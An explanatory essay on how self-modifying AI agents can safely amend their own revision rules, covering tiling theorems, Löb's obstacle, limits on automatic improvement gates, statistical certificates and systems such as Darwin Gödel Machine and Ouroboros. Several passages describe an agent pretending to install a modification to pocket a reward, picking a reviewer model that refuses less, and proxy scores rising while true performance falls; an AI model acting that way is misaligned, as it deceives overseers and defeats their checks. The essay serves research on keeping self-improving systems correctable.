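Some expected-utility agents have reason to change themselves. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that updates its probabilities on the result will refuse. If that agent could rewrite itself before the toss, it would install a rule that makes it pay.

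Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this reason for rewriting. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in, so it pays the $10. It can still respond to what it observes, since its policy can set the gate one way for a wet forecast and another way for a dry one. But it compares policies using its prior, the probabilities it started with.

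Dai proposed two versions of UDT. UDT 1.0 considers one observation at a time and chooses the action that would give the highest expected utility as its response to that observation. UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once.

The difference matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, learns that this is its second turn and presses again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares the four combinations and picks green twice. An agent using UDT 1.0 may pick red twice. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that its other choice is red, green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red on both turns and gets $5.

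### When the agent chooses a whole policy

Demski and colleagues treat a self-modification as an action that forces the agent's later responses to certain observations. They assume that for each modification there is an action that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to. Any policy that includes modifications therefore has an equivalent in which the agent only pretends to modify itself and later freely chooses the responses that the modification would have forced.

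Their first theorem assumes that policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, a condition they call Policy Fairness. A policy that includes self-modification is therefore exactly as good as the equivalent policy without it, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers the self-modifying one.

This result places no limit on the size of a modification, so it seems to cover rule amendments, although the paper does not discuss charters. Amendment B, for example, adds a two-signature requirement. A UDT 1.1 controller would do just as well without adopting B if it refused every proposal with fewer than two signatures. This argument requires the old rule to let the controller refuse, which the original clause 2 does not do, because it makes the controller adopt whatever T proves safe.

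The formalism also excludes amendments that depend on the policy they change, such as "require one more signature than the charter does now", because a modification must force specified responses. It also excludes modifications that keep overwriting each other forever, because there would then be no final policy to evaluate.

Policy Fairness leaves out several reasons people have for amending a charter. Demski and colleagues consider it unfair to penalise an agent for running on a particular kind of processor, or for being written in C++ instead of Python. They need some such assumption because an environment could otherwise punish agents for staying as they are. But suppose the reservoir's insurer reads the charter and lowers the premium if it requires two signatures. The controller would then have a reason to adopt B even if no further proposals arrived. Amendment C, the faster proof checker,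 would be worthless under Policy Fairness if it led to the same actions. In practice, it might let the controller open the gates before a storm when the slow checker would take too long.

*Probabilistic Tiling Preliminary Attempt* describes another reason to change, which can arise even in a fair environment. Suppose the environment rewards an agent for performing a "hamster dance" that it only half remembers, and another program can perform it correctly. The agent can keep its own way of choosing and copy the program's next move if it can predict that move. Otherwise, installing the program may be worth more than any move the agent could pick itself. Similarly, reservoir engineers could offer their controller a program that finds better gate settings than the controller can. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the agent can already choose every action that a modification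 could force.

Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with the first theorem either. UDT 1.1 settles all its decisions in one calculation, so the agent never has to trust one of its decisions when making another. A powerful agent could not realistically work that way, because it has to think afresh in new situations. The theorem also does not meet Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle, that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting its actions.

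### When the agent chooses one action at a time

UDT 1.0 comes closer to that principle, since it makes each decision without knowing the others. But it can also have good reason to modify itself. In the button game, suppose it could press green on its first turn and rewire itself to press green on the second. That would be worth $10, while pressing red looks worth only $4.

The second theorem excludes such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action in that policy, judged individually, also looks at least as good as the agent's action in the same situation. The button game violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but pressing green looks worse on each turn.

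The proof is by contradiction. Suppose UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a modification in some situation. Policy Fairness implies that the equivalent policy without modifications is as good as the agent's own. Policy Coordination then implies that the action this policy takes in that situation looks at least as good as the modification. That action is not a modification, which contradicts the agent's strict preference for modifying itself.

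Demski and colleagues object that the trust comes directly from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. The theorem does not show how the agent could reach that belief by considering how it makes decisions.

### Two days at the reservoir

Their third theorem tries to supply this explanation. Imagine that the controller sets the outflow to low or high on Monday and again on Tuesday. These are invented utilities for the four combinations:

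| | Tuesday low | Tuesday high |
|---|---|---|
| Monday low | 6 | 9 |
| Monday high | 4 | 7 |

On Monday, the controller can also lock Tuesday's setting. A low outflow on Monday with Tuesday locked at high is worth 9. If the controller leaves Tuesday open, it will choose high anyway, because high is worth 3 more whatever it did on Monday, so the total is still 9. Locking Tuesday at high therefore gains nothing, and locking it at low would reduce the total to 6.

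The theorem's conclusion holds even if Monday's controller does not know which setting it will choose on Tuesday. It applies to any modification made on Monday that locks Tuesday's action.

1. The modification is worth exactly as much as taking its ordinary counterpart on Monday and then freely taking the locked action on Tuesday. This is a version of the fairness assumption called Fine-Grained Fairness.
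2. That pair of actions is worth no more than the best available pair.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best Monday action, given only that Tuesday's action will be "whichever one belongs to the best pair". Demski and colleagues call this assumption Faith in Joint Argmax, where "argmax" means the option with the highest value.
4. The Tuesday action that belongs to the best pair is also the one that looks best when the controller considers Tuesday's decision alone. This is Action Coordination, and it rules out traps like the button game.
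5. The controller knows that on Tuesday it will take the action that looks best to it then. This is Knowledge of Decision Procedure. Since step 4 identified that action with the one in step 3, the condition on Tuesday's action adds nothing the controller did not already know, and it can drop it.

The modification is therefore worth at most as much as the best ordinary action on Monday. If the controller considers locking Tuesday at low, the value is 6 in step 1 and 9 from step 2 onward.

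A fifth assumption, Limited Self-Modification, limits the argument to two decisions. Each modification may force the agent's response to only one observation, and that response may not be another modification. Demski and colleagues call these restrictions severe. They prefer the theorem in the main text to an earlier version in an appendix, which has the same restrictions and assumes that learning one decision never changes the best choice for the other.

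### Not wanting a change and approving one

All three theorems put an upper limit on the value of a modification by showing that the agent has no strict preference for changing itself. To approve a change, the agent would also need a lower limit, showing that the change is at least as good as staying the same. In the example, locking Tuesday at high meets this requirement, but locking it at low does not. An agent that, like the Gödel machine, changes itself only for a strict gain would refuse both.

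The theorems also don't always give the agent a reason to keep its present rule. When a modification ties with the best ordinary action, as locking Tuesday at high does, whether the agent makes it depends on how the agent breaks ties. The engineers could tell it to change only for a strict gain. If the theorems' assumptions held, the revision rule would then persist, but the controller would also refuse every amendment the engineers proposed.

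Rewarding the controller for accepting amendments would not necessarily help. Suppose the engineers want Tuesday locked at low and give the controller 2 points on Monday for locking it. Locking is then worth 6 + 2 = 8. But the formalism lets the controller pretend to install the lock in a way that no observer can detect. It could collect the 2 points, leave Tuesday open and choose high, for a total of 11. The theorem still holds, since the controller doesn't prefer to modify itself, but the engineers have failed to amend it. They would have to inspect the code to verify the change, or withhold the points until they had seen what the controller did on Tuesday.

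Demski and colleagues hope that tiling results will eventually apply to people as well as programs. An AI system that trusted its operators in their sense would willingly let the operators modify it and would not try to influence their decision. A controller with a self-amending objective would then have no incentive to interfere with its engineers' proposals. The third theorem does not establish this, because it requires the controller to know that the other decision-maker will choose whatever looks best by the controller's own utilities and probabilities. Engineers who want to correct those utilities or probabilities do not meet that condition.

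The limit on modifications also excludes most amendments. Even "set the outflow to high on Tuesday whatever the forecast" exceeds the limit if the forecast can be wet or dry, because it forces the response to two observations. Amendment A, the narrower range, changes the gate settings on every day when the controller would have let the water rise above 7 metres or fall below 3. B forces a refusal for each of the endlessly many possible proposals with too few signatures. D and E also break the second restriction, because every additional text they would make the controller adopt is a further modification.

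### Changes that the agent cannot learn about

Demski and colleagues expect that Limited Self-Modification can be relaxed considerably, but think some limit will remain in realistic theorems, especially for agents that learn. Such an agent learns how good a choice is by seeing its consequences. If a modification changes infinitely many later decisions, directly or through an endless chain of further modifications, the agent will never have seen all its consequences. B is such a modification if nobody ever repeals it.

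This argument is weaker if the agent cares less about later years. If each year counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, everything after the twentieth year carries about 12 percent of the total weight. Twenty years under B would then reveal most of what B was worth, though not what would have happened without it. But the discount doesn't apply to the flood line, since clause 2 forbids a flood in year 500 as strictly as one next week.

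A modification can also damage an agent's ability to learn. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) shows that an agent that rewrites its own learning method can still generalise from limited data only if all the predictors it could reach through its modifications have bounded combined capacity. Capacity is roughly the range of different records that the predictors could fit. For example, there are about a million possible sequences of flood and no flood over twenty years. If the controller can adopt a predictor to match any of them, it will always find one that fits the past perfectly, so the fit will be no evidence about year 21.

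*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies a similar concern to the part of an agent that decides which changes to its own code to accept. An agent that can alter this part may keep performing well for a while but become harder to correct later. Changes to this part are rule amendments, and Theorem 3 excludes most of them. An agent that judges an amendment by its early results could therefore approve one that later stops it responding to bad results.

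### Knowing how good the next choice will be

Demski and colleagues consider Faith in Joint Argmax the most doubtful assumption in Theorem 3 apart from the limit on modifications. It requires the agent to know, or overestimate, how valuable its later action will be, though the agent need not know which action it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They think the assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

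Suppose Monday's controller has correctly calculated the four utilities in the table but thinks it may miscalculate on Tuesday, with a 90 percent chance of choosing high and a 10 percent chance of choosing low. Leaving Tuesday's choice open now has an expected utility of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7, while locking it at high still has 9. The controller strictly prefers to lock, although nothing about the reservoir has changed. An agent that doubts its own competence may thus have reason to fix its later decisions in advance.

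The proof also nests one expectation inside another, because Monday's controller has to reason about what Tuesday's controller will expect. Demski and colleagues suggest handling this with the 2013 system for reasoning about one's own probabilities, although that system can't feasibly be computed.

Logical inductors raise a different problem for UDT, because their early probabilities can be almost anything. If the controller always chose what it would have committed to at the start, it would judge every amendment by beliefs it formed before doing any serious reasoning.

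Demski and colleagues illustrate what they want instead with a variant of the coin puzzle, in which the coin has an unknown bias and you see some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what you would do after the tosses you saw, you should use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. If the predictor considers what you would do after every possible series of practice tosses, you do better to ignore the ones you saw. So a UDT agent acts on new information unless it thinks it has a good reason not to. Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own calculations the same way, but it is hard to say what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking longer. They list conditions they conjecture would be enough for a tiling theorem, such as requiring the expected value of a sum to equal the sum of the expected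 values.

### When the agent's estimates contain errors

*Tiling Without Omniscience* weakens Faith in Joint Argmax by allowing the agent to undervalue its later choice by up to some amount ε. The proof uses this assumption only once, and the later steps are exact equalities, so a modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. In the example with the doubtful controller, ε is 0.3 and locking looks better by exactly 0.3. If the controller is also slightly unsure about Action Coordination or Knowledge of Decision Procedure, those errors are added to the first, so errors of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 would allow an apparent gain of up to 0.5.

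The note then addresses whether learning can remove the errors, using a model of limited rationality by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer. In this model, an agent repeatedly tests hypotheses that each recommend an action and promise a reward. Given enough rounds and some further assumptions about the environment, the average apparent gain from self-modification falls to zero.

An agent's average error can approach zero even if it never stops making errors. Suppose the agent overvalues some modification by 1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and makes no other errors. After 10,000 rounds it has made 100 errors, which average 0.01 per round, and it will keep making them, though less and less often. This may be good enough for daily gate settings. But one error about a rule amendment could change how the controller judges all later proposals, and then the controller would no longer be the agent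 that the theorem describes.

One further assumption is that the agent does not treat its choice in one situation as evidence about its choice in another. Suppose a low outflow on Monday is always slightly better than a high one. It is worth 0.9 instead of 0.8 if the controller chooses well on Tuesday, and 0.2 instead of 0.1 if it chooses badly. The controller might still believe that it will choose badly on Tuesday if it chooses low on Monday, and well if it chooses high. It would then value low at 0.2 and high at 0.8, and pick high, the worse option.

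*Tiling Without Omniscience* offers two ways to do without this assumption. The first limits the guarantee to situations in which the agent's actual choice is best whatever it does elsewhere, but these may not include the best overall policy. In the second, the agent commits to exploring by trying every pair of actions infinitely often but less and less frequently. This exploration never requires an irreversible modification. By Fine-Grained Fairness, locking Tuesday at high is worth the same as choosing high freely on Tuesday, so the controller can learn the value of the lock without installing it. *Probabilistic Tiling Preliminary Attempt* reported that its own proof failed for agents that explore, because they sometimes take actions that do not look best. The later argument allows those actions because they become too rare to affect the average.

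Exploration is hard to defend at a dam, because if some pair of actions floods the town, the commitment requires the controller to take that pair repeatedly. The engineers could remove the dangerous actions from the list beforehand, but they would need another way to identify them. The method also works only because a lock affects a single later decision. To learn the value of B this way, the controller would have to act as though B were in force forever.

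The note retains Limited Self-Modification and lists weakening it as an open question. Its proof uses one inductor's probabilities to value both the modified and the unmodified agent. If an amendment replaces the inductor, there are two sets of probabilities, and the old agent needs a way to value decisions that the new agent will make using the new set. The note suggests that the old agent might tell the new one which comparisons matter and what standards its estimates must meet, without predicting its actions.

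This suggestion draws on work Demski began after *Understanding Trust*. In notes posted as abramdemski (2025), he recalls that Scott Garrabrant proposed improving the theorems by letting instances of UDT communicate. Demski's first proof sketch was incorrect, and he restarted the formal version several times. Communication would plausibly help in the button game, where the first instance could tell the second to press green. It is less clear how communication would help with a new inductor, since a message from the old controller cannot by itself make the new one's probabilities reliable.

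## What changes if amendments are approved by tests instead of proofs?

A controller can test a new program by running it on simulated floods and checking the water level, without understanding how the program reasons. Clause 2 could use this test: "Replace any clause, this one included, when the controller keeps the water below 9 metres in 1,000 simulated storms under the replacement." Each storm lasts 30 days, and the simulator has a time limit, so the test always finishes.

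The controller can now adopt amendment A, the narrower range. It runs the storms, finds that the water stayed below 9 metres and installs the new text. It never has to infer that a sentence is true because T proves it, so it needs no soundness schema and Löb's theorem doesn't prevent the adoption. It can adopt N, which restates the present charter, in the same way. T can prove that every amendment adopted under this clause will have passed the 1,000 storms, because the clause requires it.

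But an amendment can pass the test and still be unsafe. It might run the gates normally for 31 days and then shut them for good. T can prove both that this amendment passes and that it floods the town, so adding the axiom "whatever passes the test is safe" would make T inconsistent. The general endorsement is false here, whereas under the original clause 2 it could be true even though T could not prove it.

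The test also reveals little about rule amendments. The clause All, under which the controller adopts every proposal, passes easily because nobody submits proposals during the simulated storms. The engineers could add proposals to the simulation, including Z, the order to keep the gates shut. The clause All would then fail, but a clause that accepts every proposal except Z might still pass.

### Why no automatic test is always right

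In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on any test the engineers might use to fix this. They consider a gate, a program that reads the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and always halts with a decision to accept or reject q. Each program has a true score, which measures how good it is and may or may not be computable. A perfect gate would accept q exactly when its true score is higher than p's.

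Their main example uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise scores 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, and let q do the following:

1. Run the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, output 1.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that q can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no better than p. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement. So every gate misjudges at least one candidate. The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, provided that some program scores higher than another. It needs only a candidate that scores low if accepted and high if rejected, much like amendment K, which was safe exactly when the controller rated it as not safe enough.

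A test should accept every good amendment and reject every bad one. Either is easy to do alone, since the test could simply accept everything or reject everything.

Moser and colleagues also consider an easier task, in which a search program reads the code that generates the proposals and only has to return one improvement, if there is any, rather than judge every proposal. This is also impossible, because the first proposal can be a program that outputs 0 if the search returns it and 1 otherwise, with every later proposal a copy of p. The search then either returns a program that is no better than p or misses the only improvement.

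Randomising the gate doesn't help. If a randomised gate gave the wrong answer at most a third of the time on every input, an ordinary program could simulate all its possible coin tosses and accept whenever most of them led to acceptance, and that program would be a perfect gate. The bad candidate still exists if the gate's code is kept secret, although it is harder to find.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem about the gate alone is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Once p is fixed, whether q is better than p depends only on what q computes, and Rice's theorem covers properties of that kind. They add, for each gate, an explicit candidate that defeats it, along with the result about search and an account of which restrictions restore the guarantees. They claim no new techniques from computability theory.

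### How this limit differs from Löb's

Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about its own proofs, while Moser and colleagues' theorem limits which decisions any program can get right, whatever theory people use to study the program. For example, if T is sound, a gate that accepts a change q only when T proves that q is better never accepts a bad change. Löb's theorem allows such a gate to exist but prevents T from proving in general that the gate is reliable.

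The gate must also miss infinitely many real improvements. A program could list every pair the gate would accept by going through all the proofs in T. But no program can list every pair in which q is better than p, because it would have to confirm that p never outputs 1, and p may run forever. If the gate missed only finitely many of these pairs, a program could produce the full list by adding them to the accepted pairs, which is impossible. A stronger theory might prove some of the missed improvements, but it would still leave infinitely many unproved.

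### A rising test score and a falling true score

The search can judge every candidate's score correctly if the score itself has a time limit. Suppose a program gets credit only if it outputs 1 within a million steps, and the search considers only the first 100 proposals, with a time limit for generating each one. The search can then run every candidate for a million steps and return the first that scores higher than p. The self-referential candidate no longer causes an error. It would have to run the whole search inside itself, which takes more than a million steps, so it scores 0.

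The true score can still fall. Moser and colleagues give a series of programs in which every update raises the limited score and lowers the true one. With 20 tasks, it looks like this:

| Updates accepted | Tasks solved in time | Tasks solved too late to count | Tasks never solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

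Each update speeds up one slow solution and abandons another task. The gate detects only the speedup, even though no program in the series refers to the gate or contains code meant to mislead it.

Something similar could happen at the reservoir. Flushing silt through the gates uses capacity that would help in a 30-day storm. If the controller chose the amendments that gave the lowest water levels in the simulations, it might reduce flushing a little each time until silt had filled much of the reservoir. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger limit. A fifty-year simulation could reveal the silt buildup. They leave open how far the true score could fall if whoever writes the proposals adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

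Their theorems don't cover a gate that uses human input. EURISKO, a 1980s program that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, relied heavily on such input. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that its user had to interpret the results and remove unproductive rules by hand.

### Keeping the total risk below 5 percent

Random tests add another kind of error. If the engineers draw 1,000 storms at random for each proposal, an amendment that causes a flood in 0.3 percent of storms still has about a 5 percent chance of passing, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If they test 20 such amendments independently, the chance of rejecting them all is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Likewise, if a controller adopts 20 amendments that each have an independent 95 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is about 36 percent.

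The controller can limit the total risk of error by making each test stricter than the last. It could allow a 2.5 percent chance of error on the first proposal, 1.25 percent on the second, and keep halving the allowance after that. Even if the errors aren't independent, the chance of at least one is no greater than the sum of these allowances, which stays below 5 percent however many proposals follow.

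Stricter tests need more evidence. The table shows how many storms in a row an amendment must survive for the test to rule out a flood rate of 0.3 percent or more. It compares halving the allowance for each new proposal with a slower schedule, in which the allowance for proposal k is 5 percent divided by k(k + 1). The allowances in the slower schedule also add up to no more than 5 percent.

| Proposal | Allowance if halved each time | Storms needed | Allowance on the slower schedule | Storms needed |
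|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1,230 | 2.5% | 1,230 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 1,460 | 0.83% | 1,590 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 3,300 | 0.045% | 2,560 |
| 20 | 0.000005% | 5,610 | 0.012% | 3,010 |

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses such a schedule to replace the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with a statistical test. The test compares a candidate with the current program on the same randomly chosen cases. The system fixes the candidate and the allowance before drawing the cases, and even a failed test uses up its allowance.

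One version of the certificate works like a series of bets. The system starts with an imaginary dollar and bets, say, a fifth of its money on the candidate in each comparison. If the candidate is no better on average, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 40 dollars is at most 1 in 40. Reaching 40 dollars therefore justifies adoption at an allowance of 2.5 percent, even if the system checks its balance after every bet.

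If the tests are valid and the total error allowance is 5 percent, there is at least a 95 percent chance that every adopted change is a real improvement. In that case, the program's expected score never falls as long as the objective stays the same. This limits the chance of adopting a bad change, but not how much harm such a change could do.

The certificate requires improvement, whereas clause 2 requires only safety. If the water stays below 9 metres in every storm before and after amendment A, the comparison finds no difference and the controller refuses A. The engineers could accept amendments that are at most slightly worse, but small losses would then accumulate. Wu and colleagues mention earlier work on medical software updates that calls this "bio-creep". Testing every amendment against the same flood rate, as in the table, avoids comparing each charter with one that may already have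 deteriorated.

### What the certificates cost

In a revised version of their paper, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a program that calculates areas under 36 curves and proposes changes to its own precision setting. They ran it 2,000 times, with 40 rounds of proposals in each run. When the program judged each change on only eight comparisons, it adopted at least one change that was no improvement in 76.5 percent of runs. With certificates, it never did, and the share of curves it solved rose from 75.8 to 77.7 percent, but certificates required nearly nine times as many comparisons. A plain 5 percent test of each proposal, with no limit on the total risk of error, also produced no errors and used slightly fewer comparisons than certificates.

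The total limit made more difference in simulations with a mixture of helpful, neutral and harmful changes. Between 3.4 and 4 percent of runs contained an error under the plain test, compared with 0.2 percent or less under the total limit. But nearly all the errors it prevented were approvals of changes that had no effect. The stricter tests also rejected more helpful changes, so the programs ended up slightly worse in all four settings. A change with a small real benefit had a 28.7 percent chance of passing at a constant 5 percent allowance, but only a 4.6 percent chance at the allowance for the tenth test.

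They also trained an image classifier that could adopt new versions of itself. In 25,000 comparisons, the first new version was right and the old one wrong 3,941 times, while the reverse happened 954 times, so the system adopted the new version. The next version had looked 0.4 percentage points better during development, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the system kept its current version. These two decisions show that the procedure works in practice, but they are too few to estimate its error rate.

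If every test uses the same limited number of simple observations, such as wins and losses, the system will almost certainly stop adopting changes eventually. Wu and colleagues prove this using the fact that the allowances add up to a finite total, while each test can provide only a limited amount of evidence. The controller that starts with T(3) similarly runs out of layers, but here the engineers can avoid the problem if they keep making the tests longer.

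The main restriction on rule amendments is that they must not change the evaluator, the test data, the certificates or the record of allowances already used. Wu and colleagues point out that a certificate issued under the old rule does not authorise a change to any of these. If the controller could clear the record by amendment, it could start again with a new 5 percent allowance. With these parts fixed, T should be able to prove the bound for all future amendments at once, given an axiom that the draws are random. This is an inference from their theorem, whose proof concerns how the tests sample cases and does not rely on the soundness of T.

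### Programs that edit and test themselves

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding program rewrite itself and tested the results. The program is Python code around a language model, and it starts with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It can change its tools, prompts and workflow, but not the language model, the tests, the archive of earlier versions or the procedure that decides which version to modify next.

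A new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it doesn't outperform its parent. Better versions are more likely to produce the next generation. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes included adding more precise editing tools and making several attempts at a task before choosing one.

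The archive makes bad changes less harmful, since the system can return to an earlier version. Two ancestors of the best program on SWE-bench scored worse than their parents. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive, so that the system always built on its latest working version, it made less progress.

The Polyglot results also show that a test score can differ from what the test is meant to measure. The best program scored 38 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, compared with 30.7 percent on the full set. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to favour programs that were lucky on those particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues warn of a more serious case, in which a benchmark leaves out safety and the loop amplifies bad behaviour over successive generations.

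*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up led by the same first author, lets the program also rewrite the procedure that produces its modifications. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that determines what to improve, and the program could not change it. That worked for coding, because a program that gets better at coding also tends to get better at editing itself. The same doesn't hold for a program that reviews papers, so *Hyperagents* puts the part that does the task and the part that writes modifications into one editable program.

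Over 100 rounds, its median accuracy in predicting whether conferences had accepted papers rose from 0 to 71 percent. The starting score is misleading, because the first version did not give its answers in the required format. A better test of the new design is whether the rewritten modification procedure helps with an unfamiliar task. The researchers took procedures that had developed on paper review and robotics, and used them to improve programs for grading mathematical solutions:

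| What they transferred | Median gain in accuracy after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| The part that does the task | 10 points |
| The part that writes modifications | 62 points |
| Both parts | 63 points |

The modification procedure stayed fixed during the experiment, so the gain came from changes it had already made to itself, such as keeping a record of what had worked before. But the advantage may not last. When both kinds of program could keep changing their procedures for 200 rounds, those with a transferred start reached 64 percent and those without reached 61 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

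This is not yet a rule amendment by the definition used for the reservoir. The editable procedure generates proposals, as the controller's proof searcher finds proofs, but it doesn't determine which ones count as successful. In the main experiments, the language model, the evaluation and the method for choosing parents all stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues report only preliminary results from letting the program change that method.

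### Review by other language models

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent of the same name that comes closer to amending its own revision rule. The agent can rewrite its code, prompts, tools and parts of its review process. A panel of language models must approve each change, judging it against a written constitution. The software records a fingerprint of the change before and after the review, so nobody can alter it during the review.

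The constitution has a protected core of five principles that the agent cannot delete or demote. They allow the agent to rewrite its code and prompts but require review for self-modification, and they give the operator final authority to shut down, roll back or replace the agent. The agent cannot change the spending limit or the emergency stop. Other protections depend on a setting the owner chooses. In the most permissive mode, the agent may edit protected files if the reviewers approve.

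One copy, called Hope, has run since February 2026 and talks to the public. People can suggest changes, but Hope decides which to pursue. In 161 days it made 1,085 changes to itself. The reviewers blocked 63.5 percent of its recent attempts, but Razzhigaev and colleagues do not estimate how many harmful changes got through. Even if each adopted change independently had a 99.9 percent chance of being harmless, the chance that all 1,085 were harmless would be only about 34 percent.

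Ouroboros also scored high on several benchmarks, including 87 percent on a set of difficult command-line tasks. Those scores came from frozen copies that could not edit themselves, so they do not measure whether Hope's changes improved it.

One of Hope's changes affected its own review process. Its detailed self-reviews kept failing because they included more code than the language model could read at once, so Hope replaced the program that assembled the material with one that prioritizes the files most closely connected to the rest of the code. This fixed the fault, but it also changed which code later self-reviews would examine.

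The choice of reviewer also matters. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that an agent able to select its own language models could find one that refuses less, and they treat such a switch as a change that needs auditing. They also acknowledge that the reviewers may share the agent's blind spots. As with the reservoir's register of operators, the constitution's wording could stay the same while a change of models altered how it was interpreted.

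## Can an agent follow its revision rule without proving it safe?

An agent can clearly follow a rule it has not proved safe. Hope changed itself more than a thousand times without a proof that its review process was reliable, and the reservoir controller has run under clause 2 from the start without a proof of Safe(N). It is less clear whether an agent can also change its rule without such a proof. Amendment B, which adds a two-signature requirement, is a fair test. T can prove that the controller would adopt nothing under B that it would now refuse, but T cannot prove Safe(B).

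### Following the rule because one is built to

The controller follows clause 2 because its program runs that clause, much as officials in Suber's acceptance model follow a constitution because they accept it. But clause 2 requires a proof before every change, so the controller must refuse B. Acceptance helps with amendments only if the agent's trust in its present rule can extend to later rules.

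Morgan Rogers argues in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* that an agent can follow its revision rule without proving it safe. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's construction, a parent agent cannot build its offspring because it cannot prove that the offspring's conclusions will be true. Rogers points out that the parent can't prove this about its own conclusions either, yet it acts on them. A formal theory contains only symbols and rules for manipulating them. Whether its theorems are true of the world depends on what the symbols refer to, and no proof inside the theory can establish that. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling can reason without error and still be wrong about which moves its opponent can make.

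Rogers compares this to Hume's problem of induction, that logic alone cannot justify our expectations about the consequences of our actions. Any agent that acts on its reasoning must therefore believe, without proof, that its theory is sound as applied to its surroundings. It then has the same grounds for believing a valid proof from any source, which on Rogers's account removes the obstacle. The agent is less than certain of this belief at first, and if its conclusions turn out false, it revises the theory or its interpretation of the symbols.

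Demski objected in the comments that an agent with the belief "T is sound" has in effect moved to a stronger system, which is T(1) in the reservoir example. It can trust a successor that relies on T, but not one that also relies on the belief. If the belief were instead "T, together with this belief, is sound", the agent would be asserting that its whole system is sound, and by Löb's theorem that system would be inconsistent.

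Rogers replied that the belief concerns only how the agent applies finished proofs and is not part of its reasoning, so two agents can trust each other if each accepts only proofs in T. Demski argued that if only the successor is restricted to T, it is weaker than the agent that built it, and if the builder is restricted to T as well, it cannot approve the successor. Demski later conceded that insisting on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle had been a mistake, but still did not understand Rogers's approach.

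Rogers's belief is enough for the controller to delegate a proof search to a larger computer and rely on the resulting proof in T as if it had found the proof itself. Amendment B requires more. Today's controller could use the belief to approve B if its successor would adopt only amendments that T alone proves safe, but that successor could not approve a later amendment the way today's controller approved B. If the successor keeps that ability, today's controller has to trust the belief as well as T, which is Demski's objection.

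Rogers also points out that people trust their own reasoning every day. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing an argument based on Gödel's theorem, doubts that we can reason coherently about our own mathematical attitudes. He extends arithmetic with the principle that whatever I know is true, and considers a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence". Sentences of this kind led to a contradiction in the two Löb-safe logics. So people may rely on their reasoning successfully without having a consistent way to endorse all of it.

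The engineers could still use acceptance by writing the relative standard into the charter. The controller would take the original rule as given. It could then adopt B but not D, because trust in T does not justify trust in a stronger theory.

### A core that no amendment may touch

The engineers could instead make permanent the part of the controller that judges amendments, as the header does for signatures and Ouroboros does for its five principles. Everything outside this core could become far more capable while the core stayed simple enough for people to verify. Because the core would never be replaced, there would be no new judging procedure to trust.

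Whether B passes depends on what the core contains. If the header fixes the number of signatures at one, the controller must reject B, even though B would only make the rule stricter. If the header reads the number from the charter and lets it rise, B passes. The engineers therefore have to foresee which changes people will want and design the core to allow them.

The engineers can't use an amendment to repair a flaw in the header that they failed to foresee. Suppose the header checks digital signatures, and thirty years later a mathematician discovers how to forge them. An amendment can't introduce a new signature scheme, because the header rejects any charter that does not begin with the old header. T's proof that every amendment will carry two valid signatures still holds, but now anyone can produce them. The engineers would have to replace the hardware, and anyone else with access to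 the hardware could remove the header too.

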